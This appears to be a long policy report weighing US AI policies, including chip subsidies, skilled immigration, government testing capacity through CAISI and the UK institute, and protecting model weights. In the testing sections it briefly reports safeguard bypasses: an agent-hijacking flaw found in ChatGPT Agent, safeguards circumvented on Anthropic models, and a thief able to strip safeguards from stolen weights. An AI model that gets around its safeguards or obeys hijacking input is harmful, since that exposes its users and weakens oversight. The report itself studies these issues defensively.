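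Advanced fabs are less dependent on AI than a power plant that can serve only one data center. TSMC's Arizona fab already makes chips for phones, tablets and watches, which people will buy even if AI stalls. Sullivan and Feldman also favor long-term support for advanced manufacturing in a world where AI stays limited but China is racing. An unused fab could serve as spare capacity in a crisis if its owner kept the machines and staff ready, but a company that is losing money has little reason to do this unless someone pays for it.

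Older ("mature") chips are less exposed to an AI bust because cars and many other products use them. Only about 10 percent of the award money announced by January 2025 went to mature and current-generation chips, while 59 percent went to the most advanced processors. TSMC and other large manufacturers plan to make fewer mature chips, so these could run short even if AI demand collapses.

### Does moving production put Taiwan at risk?

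The journalist Craig Addison popularized the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. The idea is that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island, because China would hesitate to destroy factories it depends on and the United States has an economic reason to defend them. That protection could weaken if production moves to Arizona.

If American fabs would prevent 10 percent of the loss from a crisis, even an increase of about 11 percent in the probability of one, such as from 2 percent a year to just over 2.2 percent, would cancel the entire benefit. No intelligence agency could measure such a small change. With that increase, the subsidy would cost $10 billion a year without reducing the expected loss, and this counts only the harm to the American economy.

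One reply to the shield argument is that TSMC's most advanced production remains in Taiwan. TSMC aims to start volume production with its A14 process in 2028 but has given no date for Arizona. Its third Arizona fab should make 2-nanometer chips by the end of the decade, but AMD already sells the generation of processors it plans to make there on that process. The United States will therefore depend on Taiwan for years. The reply is fair, but the same dependence limits the value of the insurance, because fabs that leave the country almost as dependent on Taiwan as before can't prevent much of the loss.

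A different reply is that chips may never have protected Taiwan much. China claimed the island long before TSMC existed, and its leaders might accept a severe economic loss to take it. The United States would also find it harder to defend Taiwan if a blockade cut off replacement chips for American weapons. That risk is a persuasive reason to secure a small supply of military chips, which would leave the rest of the US economy as dependent on Taiwan as before. It does not justify trying to make the United States independent of the island.

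### Political favor and subsidy contests

Companies that rely on subsidies also come to depend on the officials who grant them. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents that show how the government obtained its stake in Intel. A Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary given to Intel's directors, he warned that saying no would have consequences he couldn't predict. An Intel shareholder is suing the board and the department over the deal. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the money.

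Whatever the court decides, other companies have learned that a new administration may reopen a signed award. Tariff exemptions could also leave companies dependent on the administration in office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants a broad chip tariff that exempts companies committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Unless the law defines a sufficient commitment, officials will have to decide which companies pay the tariff.

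Supporters of the Intel deal can answer that taxpayers should share in the profits they help create. The deal also gives the government the right to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, which discourages a sale. But the government could have secured both benefits without dropping the milestones. Tax credits leave less room for favoritism, since any company whose plant meets the rules can claim them, but they also pay companies for fabs they would have built anyway.

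Allies can waste money by competing for the same chip factory. If the United States and Japan each offer $3 billion for a plant that either could have attracted for $1 billion, the winner spends an extra $2 billion and the two countries together gain no more chips. European governments also offer chip subsidies, which adds to the pressure to outbid one another.

The remedy is to count some allied capacity as part of the same insurance. TSMC finished a plant for mature chips in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2024 and is building an advanced one beside it. Both could supply American customers if Taiwan were cut off. Relying on them would let the United States spend its money on production steps that its allies lack. This protection is imperfect because a war over Taiwan might also disrupt shipping from Japan and South Korea.

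### How much support is justified?

A program can pass the insurance test as a whole while much of its spending fails. Suppose the first $3 billion a year pays for packaging and for the chips that defense and vital services need, and would prevent $60 billion of the loss in a crisis. That part breaks even if the yearly probability of a crisis is 5 percent. The other $7 billion pays for general capacity and would prevent another $40 billion of the loss, so it breaks even only at 17.5 percent. The whole program breaks even at 10 percent, as in the starting case. A government that put the risk at 12 percent would therefore approve all of it, even though the $7 billion for general capacity would exceed the expected loss it prevents.

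One of the more defensible CHIPS Act subsidies is the Secure Enclave, a small program that sets aside $3.5 billion to supply the military and intelligence agencies securely with advanced chips. Those agencies need chips in every AI future, and they can guarantee some of the demand themselves. Support for packaging is also more defensible because it makes existing fabs more useful in a crisis. Both are low-regret at a modest scale, but neither is strictly no-regret, because the government could lose money if no crisis comes.

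Support for general chip capacity stops being low-regret when the public pays a large share of the cost of a fab that depends on the AI boom for customers. A subsidy is hard to justify at all if the company would build the fab without it. If the government does pay, it should require milestones for actual production, and the plan should include a place outside Taiwan to package the chips.

The tax credit meets few of these conditions, and Congress has to decide by the end of December whether to extend it. The trade group SEMI brought industry tax specialists to Washington to ask for an extension (Read, *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*). In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues for letting it expire as the easiest way to stop subsidizing data centers. But the credit also supports chips that have nothing to do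 with AI, so ending it entirely would go too far. A narrower credit for packaging and mature chips would keep the more useful part, while fabs for advanced AI chips could rely on existing customer demand.

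## Does admitting more skilled immigrants help on any timeline?

Training the equipment installers that TSMC lacked in Arizona takes years, and so does training AI researchers. Admitting people who already have these skills can take only months and costs the public almost nothing, so immigration is an obvious candidate for a no-regret move. In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, Sexton urges lawmakers to overhaul high-skill visas to bring more foreign AI talent to work in the United States. But US policy has moved in the opposite direction since September 2025, and studies disagree about how much skilled immigrants help the firms that hire them.

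### The routes and their limits

Many of the immigrants who shape American AI arrive as students. Graduates in technical fields can usually work for up to three years under a program called Optional Practical Training, and then they need another immigration status to keep working.

| Route | Who qualifies | Yearly limit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B visa | Graduates whom an employer hires for a specialist job | 85,000, including 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees | A lottery |
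| O-1 visa | People with "extraordinary ability", shown by awards, publications or high pay | None | A high and rather vague standard |
| Employment-based green card | Mostly workers with a sponsoring employer, who become permanent residents | About 140,000, including spouses and children | Limits by country of birth, which mean waits of a decade or more for many Indians |

Universities, nonprofit research organizations and government research bodies can hire H-1B workers outside the cap, as the law firm Wolfsdorf Rosenthal explains in *DHS Proposes Unprecedented $103,265 Fee for H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions*, but AI companies and start-ups cannot. For fiscal year 2026, employers registered 343,981 candidates for the 85,000 places under the cap. IFP estimates that the government had to select about 120,000 of them, because many selections never lead to a visa, so each candidate had about a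 35 percent chance of being selected.

### Where policy stands in late 2026

On September 19, 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. His stated reason was to protect Americans from losing jobs to lower-paid foreigners (Associated Press, *What to know about Trump's US$100,000 H-1B visa fee*, 2026).

Federal courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. A judge in Washington, D.C., upheld it in December 2025. In June 2026, a judge in Massachusetts ruled for twenty states that the fee was a tax, which the president had no authority to impose. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that on July 24 an appeals court refused to let the government keep collecting the fee during its appeal. In September, Trump extended the proclamation for another year. According to the law firm Klasko, he could do so because the Massachusetts judge had set aside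 only the agencies' policy for carrying it out. The law firm Fredrikson doesn't expect the appeals court's final decision until 2027.

The lottery has also changed, and a candidate now gets between one and four entries depending on the job's wage level, according to National Law Review's *Weighted Odds* (2026). The government sets those levels separately for each occupation and area, so they measure seniority better than talent. A new AI researcher in San Francisco may count as entry-level on a salary that would put someone in a lower-paid field at the top level.

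Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) simulated both changes using the candidates for fiscal year 2024. About 60 percent of them would have been subject to the fee, mostly computing workers with no more than a bachelor's degree. Of those subject to the fee, 1 percent had a doctorate, compared with 7.8 percent of those exempt. Three-quarters of the exempt group had been students in the United States. The kind of people who become AI researchers would therefore largely have been exempt.

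A second proposal would apply even to people already in the country. In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), which would charge $103,265 for every petition under the cap, starting with those for fiscal year 2028. Fortune (2026) explains that DHS got this figure by dividing the $8.8 billion a year that it says the government spends on immigration by the 85,000 visas available under the cap.

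DHS assumes that employers will still fill all 85,000 places. Its main evidence is a working paper by the economist George Borjas, who estimates that H-1B workers earn 16 percent less than similar Americans, so that many employers would still save money after paying. Jiaxin He and Adam Ozimek corrected what they considered errors in the paper and got a gap of 5 percent. Michael Clemens made other corrections and found that H-1B workers earn 6 percent more. IFP put each estimate into Borjas's model, and also looked at how employers behaved while the first fee was in force:

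| Basis of the estimate | H-1B pay relative to similar Americans | Fall in new visas under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Borjas | 16% lower | None |
| Ozimek and He | 5% lower | 13% |
| Clemens | 6% higher | 38% |
| IFP's survey of employers | – | 36% |
| Response to the 2025 fee | – | 75% |

IFP favors more skilled immigration, and the last row probably overstates the effect because some employers may have been waiting for the courts to rule. But registrations fall by 63 percent even in Borjas's model, and the cap would go unfilled if they fell by more than about 65 percent. DHS assumes the most favorable case in the table.

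### How much American AI depends on immigrants

IFP reported in 2025 that most researchers in the United States with a doctorate in AI were born abroad, and that immigrants had founded 66 percent of the top AI start-ups. Of those immigrant founders, 72 percent first came on student visas. (Counts of founders usually include any company with at least one immigrant among several founders, so the 66 percent overstates how many of these companies would not exist without immigration.)

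The think tank MacroPolo traced the backgrounds of researchers who published papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

Most foreign AI researchers who come to the United States stay. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2019 that more than 80 percent of foreigners who earned American doctorates in AI remained in the country for at least the next few years. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one. These people came under the old rules, so the figures can't show how many students will choose another country because of the new ones.

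### What the visa lotteries reveal about firms

A firm that hires many immigrants may be growing for other reasons, so comparing it with a firm that hires none proves little. The H-1B lottery avoids this problem because it allocates visas at random among applicants.

In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022), Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen used the visa lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. Those lotteries covered only petitions that arrived on the day the cap was reached. The researchers linked winners and losers to tax and patent records and found that an extra visa had no significant effect on patents. Each extra visa increased the firm's total workforce by less than one person, so the newcomer at least partly replaced someone else. They also found some evidence of lower pay and higher profits.

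Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner found a much better result for start-ups in *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (2022). Start-ups that won a larger share of their lottery entries produced more patents and were more likely to raise further money, and to go public or find a buyer.

Britta Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024) uses the H-1B visa lotteries and the sharp cut in the visa cap in 2004 to compare multinational firms that relied heavily on the visa with others that did not. The firms that lost access hired more people at their foreign branches, especially in Canada, India and China. The most international firms added about 0.9 jobs abroad for each visa refused.

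The type of firm probably explains most of the disagreement. A start-up with ten employees may depend on one specialist, but one more engineer makes little difference to a company with thousands, and many H-1B employers are IT service firms that seldom patent. A later study of the first large lottery, in 2007, by Parag Mahajan and colleagues (2024) supports this explanation. It found that winning firms grew and survived longer, with no net loss of jobs for American graduates there. The effects were strongest in small, productive firms that relied on skilled labor.

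Patent counts can miss some of a start-up's gains, since investors may value it for software that it never patents. Firm-level studies can overstate the gain to the country, because a start-up that wins a visa may take customers or funding from one that lost. They can also understate it, because they miss ideas that spread to other companies. Giovanni Peri, Kevin Shih and Chad Sparber compared whole cities. According to IFP, their results imply that the inflow of technical workers, largely on H-1B visas, accounted for 30 to 50 percent of US productivity growth between 1990 and 2010. That is hard to reconcile with the small effects in the Doran study. The city-level figure deserves less confidence than the lottery results, because cities did not receive these workers by lottery.

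None of these studies is about leading AI researchers, who often use the O-1 visa. The closest historical case is Nazi Germany's dismissal of Jewish scientists. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) found that US patents rose by 31 percent in the fields of chemists who fled to America, compared with the fields of other German chemists. So a few exceptional people can matter a great deal, even if the average H-1B worker adds little to patenting.

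### Does the gain survive fast or disappointing AI?

Only some immigration routes are quick. The government can decide an O-1 petition within weeks if the employer pays for faster processing. The H-1B lottery runs once a year, with registration in March and work starting in October. A company that finds a candidate abroad in April 2027 has missed that year's registration and cannot employ the person in the United States on a new H-1B before October 2028. Lifland and colleagues think AI may be able to automate all white-collar work by then.

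On a short timeline, the most useful reforms are therefore those agencies can make without Congress. IFP's 2025 proposals include setting objective standards for AI workers applying for O-1 visas and certain green cards, allowing visa renewals inside the United States, and adding AI jobs to a list of shortage occupations so employers can skip part of the green-card process.

If AI disappoints, skilled immigrants can do other work, which gives them an advantage over a power plant with one customer. IFP estimates that people who arrive on H-1B visas over the next ten years will pay about $133 billion in federal taxes during that time. This overstates the gain, because Americans would have filled some of the jobs and paid taxes too, and because it leaves out the cost of public services. But the government needs to spend very little in advance. The immigrants themselves would bear much of the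 harm from a slump, since H-1B workers who lose their jobs generally have 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave.

Fast progress creates a different problem, because each added researcher may contribute less once AI does much of the research. Suppose research output grows with the square root of research labor because the compute for experiments is fixed. In a field with 1,000 researchers, 100 more raise output by about 4.9 percent. If AI then does the work of another 9,000 researchers, the same 100 people raise output by only 0.5 percent. The percentage gain falls by about nine-tenths, but total output is about three times larger by then, so the absolute gain falls by about two-thirds.

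This example assumes that people and AI do the same work. If people are still needed to choose research questions or judge results that a computer can't check, AI could make each good researcher more valuable. METR's finding that models were only "borderline above the bar" at designing new tests suggests that such researchers are still needed in late 2026. Junior staff whose work is easy to check are less protected from being replaced.

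Many recent graduates were already struggling to find suitable work in 2026. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that in June, 5.7 percent of recent graduates were unemployed and 42 percent were underemployed, usually meaning that their jobs did not require a degree. Both figures had barely changed since September 2025, although the administration says new H-1B applications at US consulates fell by 97 percent.

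This is weak evidence that the restrictions failed to help Americans. Workers chosen in the 2026 lottery could not start until October, after the period these figures cover, and employers still filed enough petitions to fill the cap, mostly by replacing candidates abroad with people already in the country. The figures do show that a large increase in junior foreign hiring would come at a bad time, whether or not AI is causing the weak market.

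### Local wages and the countries people leave

The wage objection is strongest for workers in the same occupation as the immigrants. John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales (2017) modeled the technology boom of the 1990s and estimated that without immigration, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6 to 5.1 percent more in 2001, and 6.1 to 10.8 percent more Americans would have worked in the field. Consumers gained from cheaper technology, and so did workers whose skills complemented the immigrants'. A policy can therefore be no-regret for the country as a whole and still leave many programmers worse off.

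Employers may also train fewer local workers if they can hire trained ones from abroad. Part of the existing H-1B charges pays for training and scholarships for Americans, and a moderately higher fee could pay for more, but a fee so high that few employers pay it would not. Employers paid the first $100,000 fee on about 700 petitions that were approved, or roughly $70 million in total. That is less than 1 percent of what DHS wants to raise each year with the second fee.

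Emigration takes trained engineers from their home countries, but the chance to leave also encourages others to train. Khanna and Morales found that when US visas were easier to get, more Indians studied computer science, and many of them stayed and helped build India's software industry. In the Philippines, Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides estimated that nine more nurses qualified for each one who left for the United States. This argument is less convincing for AI, because a country can expand a nursing school quickly but cannot easily replace the few professors who can supervise doctoral students in machine learning.

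### Espionage and the cost of broad suspicion

Some immigrants steal technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying files about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was involved with technology firms in China. A single theft can be worth far more than an average worker contributes over a career, so a low rate of espionage doesn't prove that the benefits of admitting more skilled immigrants exceed the losses.

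The United States has already tried a broad crackdown. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative to pursue economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases and found that only about a quarter included charges of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. Many of the cases against academics were about undisclosed links to China.

Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities, and 61 percent felt pressure to leave the country. Those most worried may have been the most likely to respond, but records of where scientists publish also show departures. Researchers at Stanford found that the number of China-born scientists leaving the United States rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and that about two-thirds of them went to China. The pandemic and better job offers in China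 probably account for some of this, but the initiative, which was meant to keep knowledge from China, also seems to have led some scientists to move there.

Refusing all Chinese researchers would do far more harm, because they make up a large share of the top researchers at American institutions. It also wouldn't stop Americans who steal for money. An employer can limit which files each person can open without having to predict, as a visa officer must, what that person might do years later.

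### Where more immigration stops being no-regret

The case is strongest for experienced researchers and founders. They can start soon, their skills are useful even if AI stalls, and AI is less likely to replace them quickly. Clearer O-1 standards and faster green cards for a few thousand more of them each year would cost little. If the American lead in AI turns out to be harmful, as Marsh thinks possible, the same researchers could add to the harm, though they could also work on safety.

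Raising the H-1B cap for everyone would mostly admit people without doctorates. Doctorate holders won only 5.7 percent of the places in the Penn Wharton simulation of the old lottery, and at most 9.5 percent with the fee, the new weighting and higher official wage levels. The value of a larger cap therefore depends much more on demand for ordinary programmers, which fast AI progress might reduce. Raising the cap stops being a no-regret move when it is worthwhile only if junior technical hiring recovers. Congress could limit the risk by letting the cap rise only when pay and employment in the relevant occupations are rising.

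Selecting workers by fee or salary also has drawbacks. If employers want H-1B workers mainly because they are cheaper, the $100,000 fee would remove many candidates but keep those who save their employers the most. In that version of the Penn Wharton simulation, the fee lowers the winners' average pay by $3,606. Choosing the highest salaries would avoid this but favor large companies over start-ups, where the lottery studies found the clearest benefits. A separate allocation for new firms with credible outside investors would help, although officials would have to watch for sham companies.

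Screening is worthwhile as long as it examines a person's record and the technology they will work with. A 2020 US proclamation already bars graduate students with ties to Chinese institutions that the US government links to military technology. This is narrower than a ban by nationality, but it can still exclude someone for having attended one of those institutions at 18. Applicants need a chance to respond to such suspicions and a decision within weeks, because a strong researcher who waits a year for clearance will probably take a job in another country.

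## Is technical expertise inside government always worth having?

Technical expertise inside government is the strongest candidate for a true no-regret move, because it makes most of the other candidates work better and costs far less than chip factories or power lines. Immigration officers need expert advice to decide whether an AI researcher has "extraordinary ability." So do officials who enforce chip export controls and regulators who check that a data center can cut its power use on request. Yet in 2026 the main American office for AI expertise lost two directors and stopped publishing its findings.

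### What the experts would do

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the government needs situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response.

Situational awareness means knowing what AI can do and what is coming. Staff test new models, including Chinese ones, and check companies' evidence about their own models. Running a published test is easier than finding out what a model can really do. IFP points out that a model's score depends on the software around it, so testers have to try different setups. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty.

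Agile policymaking means changing rules quickly when the evidence changes. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months after the bill passed the legislature, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to correct the threshold, while an agency with competent staff could have updated a regulation much sooner.

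Incident response means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. CNAS recommends regular exercises with AI companies, a review after each incident, and a role for the AI industry in a planned center where banks, utilities and others would share reports of AI-enabled attacks. The US government was poorly prepared this spring, when Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after it came out.

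### The American and British testers

CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025, and this autumn renamed it again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most writing about it uses the older name. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025.

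Both offices test models with the companies' permission, often before release, and share some results with each other. In September 2025, OpenAI described what it had learned from both. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI itself could have taken control of the agent's session about half the time and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute examined unreleased versions of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led the company to change the safeguards.

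These findings changed what a company did, but a government decision that either office changed is harder to find. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's models may come closest. They found significant security weaknesses, and the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) credits them with helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

CAISI's role has shrunk since then. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models. It made the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA responsible for a classified test of how well models can hack. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported a week later that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Budd asked the White House to keep CAISI involved and let it publish.

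CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November, ABC News found that CAISI still had no permanent head and was not publishing, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

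### What a stronger office would cost

IFP drew up two budgets for CAISI based on the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. A "limited" CAISI could run basic tests and set baseline standards, while an "equipped" one could carry out every task.

| Version of CAISI | Yearly budget |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for 2026 | $10 million |
| The same, plus one year's share of a federal loan | $15 million |
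| IFP's limited version | $26 million |
| The president's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's equipped version | $84 million |
| Bipartisan draft bill, fiscal years 2027 to 2029 | $100 million |

IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for every employee and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. It adds 10 percent for overhead, then another 18 percent of the new total, 10 for outside contracts and 8 for compute. At that rate, $84 million pays for about 184 people.

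The estimate may be low. IFP assumes that many tests can run for years before they need major updates, but METR needed a new, harder set of tasks to measure this year's models. But the figure IFP draws from its comparison with Britain looks too high. IFP says the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. US federal spending is only about four times British government spending, so a British institute with an $80 million budget would correspond to a US one with a little over $300 million.

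Each of these sums is small compared with the cost of the other candidate policies, except visa and permitting reforms, which cost the government similarly little. The $6.6 billion grant to TSMC would pay for an equipped CAISI for 78 years. The chip subsidies in the earlier insurance example cost $10 billion a year, about 120 times as much as an equipped CAISI.

Congress could build some of its own expertise even more cheaply. Marsh proposes a joint committee that would bring together the best-informed members of both houses for two years, with a specialist staff and the power to demand confidential information from AI companies.

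The $100 million a year comes from a discussion draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Winter and Bullock support a stronger CAISI but warn against overriding state laws before Congress has agreed on what should replace them. If Congress funds CAISI but removes the only binding rules on AI companies, the package could fail the no-regret test even though CAISI passes it on its own.

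### Why money alone does not bring in experts

Leading AI companies can pay many times what the government offers. The salary IFP assumes is already at the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, so CAISI would need special authority to pay senior researchers more. Winter and Bullock also blame slow, outdated hiring procedures. Marsh adds that demands for political loyalty lead to bad advice, because an administration that hires only people who share its exact views on AI will have no one to tell it when those views are wrong. Researchers may also dislike working under managers who know little about AI.

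Staff cuts make recruitment harder still, because someone with a secure and well-paid job has little reason to join an agency that may soon dismiss its newest staff. CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, since Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Its acting director planned to hire about 300 people, less than a third of the number lost.

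Britain has done better. Both Conservative and Labour governments set the institute a performance target for hiring researchers from leading AI companies. Its early senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. One institute isn't much evidence, but it suggests that steady political support and interesting work can make up for some of the difference in pay.

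The US government could get around its hiring rules in several ways. Agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, and Marsh suggests a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call up in an emergency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research center that the government would fund but an outside organization would run, so civil-service pay limits would not apply. Borrowing staff is the fastest option, but many would leave after a year or two and take their knowledge with them.

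### Does it pay off in every future?

If AI disappoints, agencies will still buy AI systems and criminals will still misuse existing ones, so testers will have work to do. If that work runs out, Congress can shrink the office. Each year of delay would waste at most $84 million, and most of the staff would easily find other jobs.

If AI advances quickly, the main danger is that the experts arrive too late. Under the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, an office that takes years to build might not be fully staffed until after AI can automate white-collar work. But unlike a half-built transmission line, a partly staffed office is still useful. Ten experts on loan could start testing models and running emergency exercises within months, and they could also help work out how to verify an agreement with China.

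Suppose officials make one decision a year that wastes $10 billion, the yearly cost of the chip subsidies, if they get it wrong. A testing office that costs $84 million would break even if it lowered the chance of a mistake by 0.84 percentage points. That seems achievable even if AI improves only slowly.

Technical expertise helps only if decision-makers listen to it. An office that tests models well but has no influence prevents no mistakes, and the government loses its $84 million whether AI advances or not. CAISI's troubles in 2026 are therefore a more serious challenge to the no-regret claim than a plateau in AI would be. CNAS proposed making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks partly to give it that influence. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes that no statute authorizes CAISI, which makes it easier for an administration to sideline.

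### Relying on the companies it tests

CAISI can test a private model only if the company cooperates, and it sees only what the company chooses to show. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 AI companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. At METR's latest rate of growth, a two-month lead means a time horizon nearly 50 percent longer. The June order mainly covers models that companies plan to release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without telling anyone. The government knows even less about Safe Superintelligence, an AI company that has never released a model.

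A tester who depends on AI companies' goodwill may hesitate to publish results that embarrass them. These companies also want to hire the people who can test the best models, so a government tester may be thinking about the next job. Funding can create similar conflicts. IFP wants Congress to set up a foundation through which industry and charities could support NIST's offices, including CAISI. This would help with recruitment, but a company's money could buy influence over the office that tests its products. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may want free, credible testing, or it may prefer a friendly tester to a strict regulator.

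Supporters can reply that going without this expertise is worse. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI now rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. Private auditors could do more of the evaluation, but Winter and Bullock point out that the leading proposals for private regulation still need a competent government office to decide which auditors to trust.

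That reply is good as long as the government runs its tests honestly. An office controlled by the companies it tests could be worse than none, because people would trust its approval. The best protection is to publish the results so that outsiders can check them, except for details that would help an attacker. Congress should also pay the testers' salaries. The office could still be wrong about a model, but with both measures in place, a company would find it much harder to buy a favorable result or hide a bad one.

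### Would an expert government regulate too soon?

Experts who look for dangers will find some, and officials may then feel they have to act. Winter and Bullock call this the problem of giving the government a hammer. They answer that testing, hiring and reporting rules don't restrict what a company may build, and that elected officials should supervise any agency that goes further. They also argue that an ignorant government won't stay out of AI for long, and that if something alarming happens, it will intervene badly.

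An episode in June supports them. After a demonstration that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner, including its foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone in response. Eighteen days later, after the company had made progress on its safeguards, Commerce lifted the controls on Fable. The America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded, considers the controls to have been necessary to protect national security.

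But the British institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Officials can therefore learn little from a successful attack alone. They need to know how much skill the attack takes and what an attacker could then do that other models don't already allow. People who had measured both might have suggested a narrower restriction or explained why a broad one was justified.

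The episode doesn't remove the worry entirely. A better-staffed office would find more weaknesses, and each could become a reason for another restriction. Marsh concedes that adding experts could do more harm than good by making bad regulation or a government takeover of the industry more likely, but thinks this risk is minor compared with the benefits. A government with more expertise might also decide to race China harder.

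### Keeping the expertise out of one pair of hands

A president who wanted to use AI against political opponents would need people who understood it. Marsh thinks the United States is fairly well protected against a coup and that company leaders acting in secret are the greater danger. Winter and Bullock take the risk from government more seriously. They cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which they believe the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. Their proposed remedies include a law limiting officials to AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

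Hiring testers adds little to this danger if Congress and the public can see their work. In 2026, the government moved toward secrecy instead. Under the June order, the head of the NSA decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and money, as some observers told ABC News, but a tester who answers informally to the president's staff will find it harder to report that the president's policy is failing.

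This strengthens the case for Marsh's joint committee. Congress had its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it stopped funding them in 1995. Without similar help, its members must rely on the executive branch or the companies to explain what the tests mean. Either one is easier to win over than three separate groups of experts.

### When testing becomes licensing

Technical expertise in government is close to a no-regret move as long as officials only test models, read reports and give advice. Requiring companies to report on their most capable internal models, as the America First Policy Institute suggests, adds a small burden and gives testers much better information. Compulsory testing is a bigger burden because it can delay a release, but a short deadline limits the delay.

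Officials gain a different kind of power when they can block a model, choose its customers or direct a company's research. Whether blocking a model is worthwhile depends on how dangerous it is and how much good it would have done. People disagree about both, so no such power can be no-regret. If AI proves safe and useful, the losses from a licensing office's delays could far exceed the $84 million it costs to run.

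The United States may already have come close to licensing AI models without a licensing law. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted new models in June during a government review. The testing program is officially voluntary, but a company that has just seen the Commerce Department impose export controls on a competitor may not feel free to refuse. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut the president's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026).

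A government can prepare for licensing without starting it. CNAS recommends that officials plan now how to require testing if voluntary cooperation fails. Little is lost if nobody uses the plan. It should state what evidence would trigger the new powers, how long officials could delay a model, and how a company could appeal. Congress could then debate those powers before an emergency forces officials to improvise them.

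## Is protecting model weights from theft good in every future?

A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without permission from the company that made it. Licensing and export controls limit who may use a model, but they cannot stop a thief who already has a copy. Basic protection against theft is probably a no-regret move, because few people want criminals or hostile governments to be able to run stolen models. The strictest protection is expensive, slows research and hides what AI companies are doing, so whether protecting weights is good in every future depends on how much security a government asks for.

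### What a thief would gain

Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief gets the trained model for almost nothing and, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, can also remove the company's safeguards.

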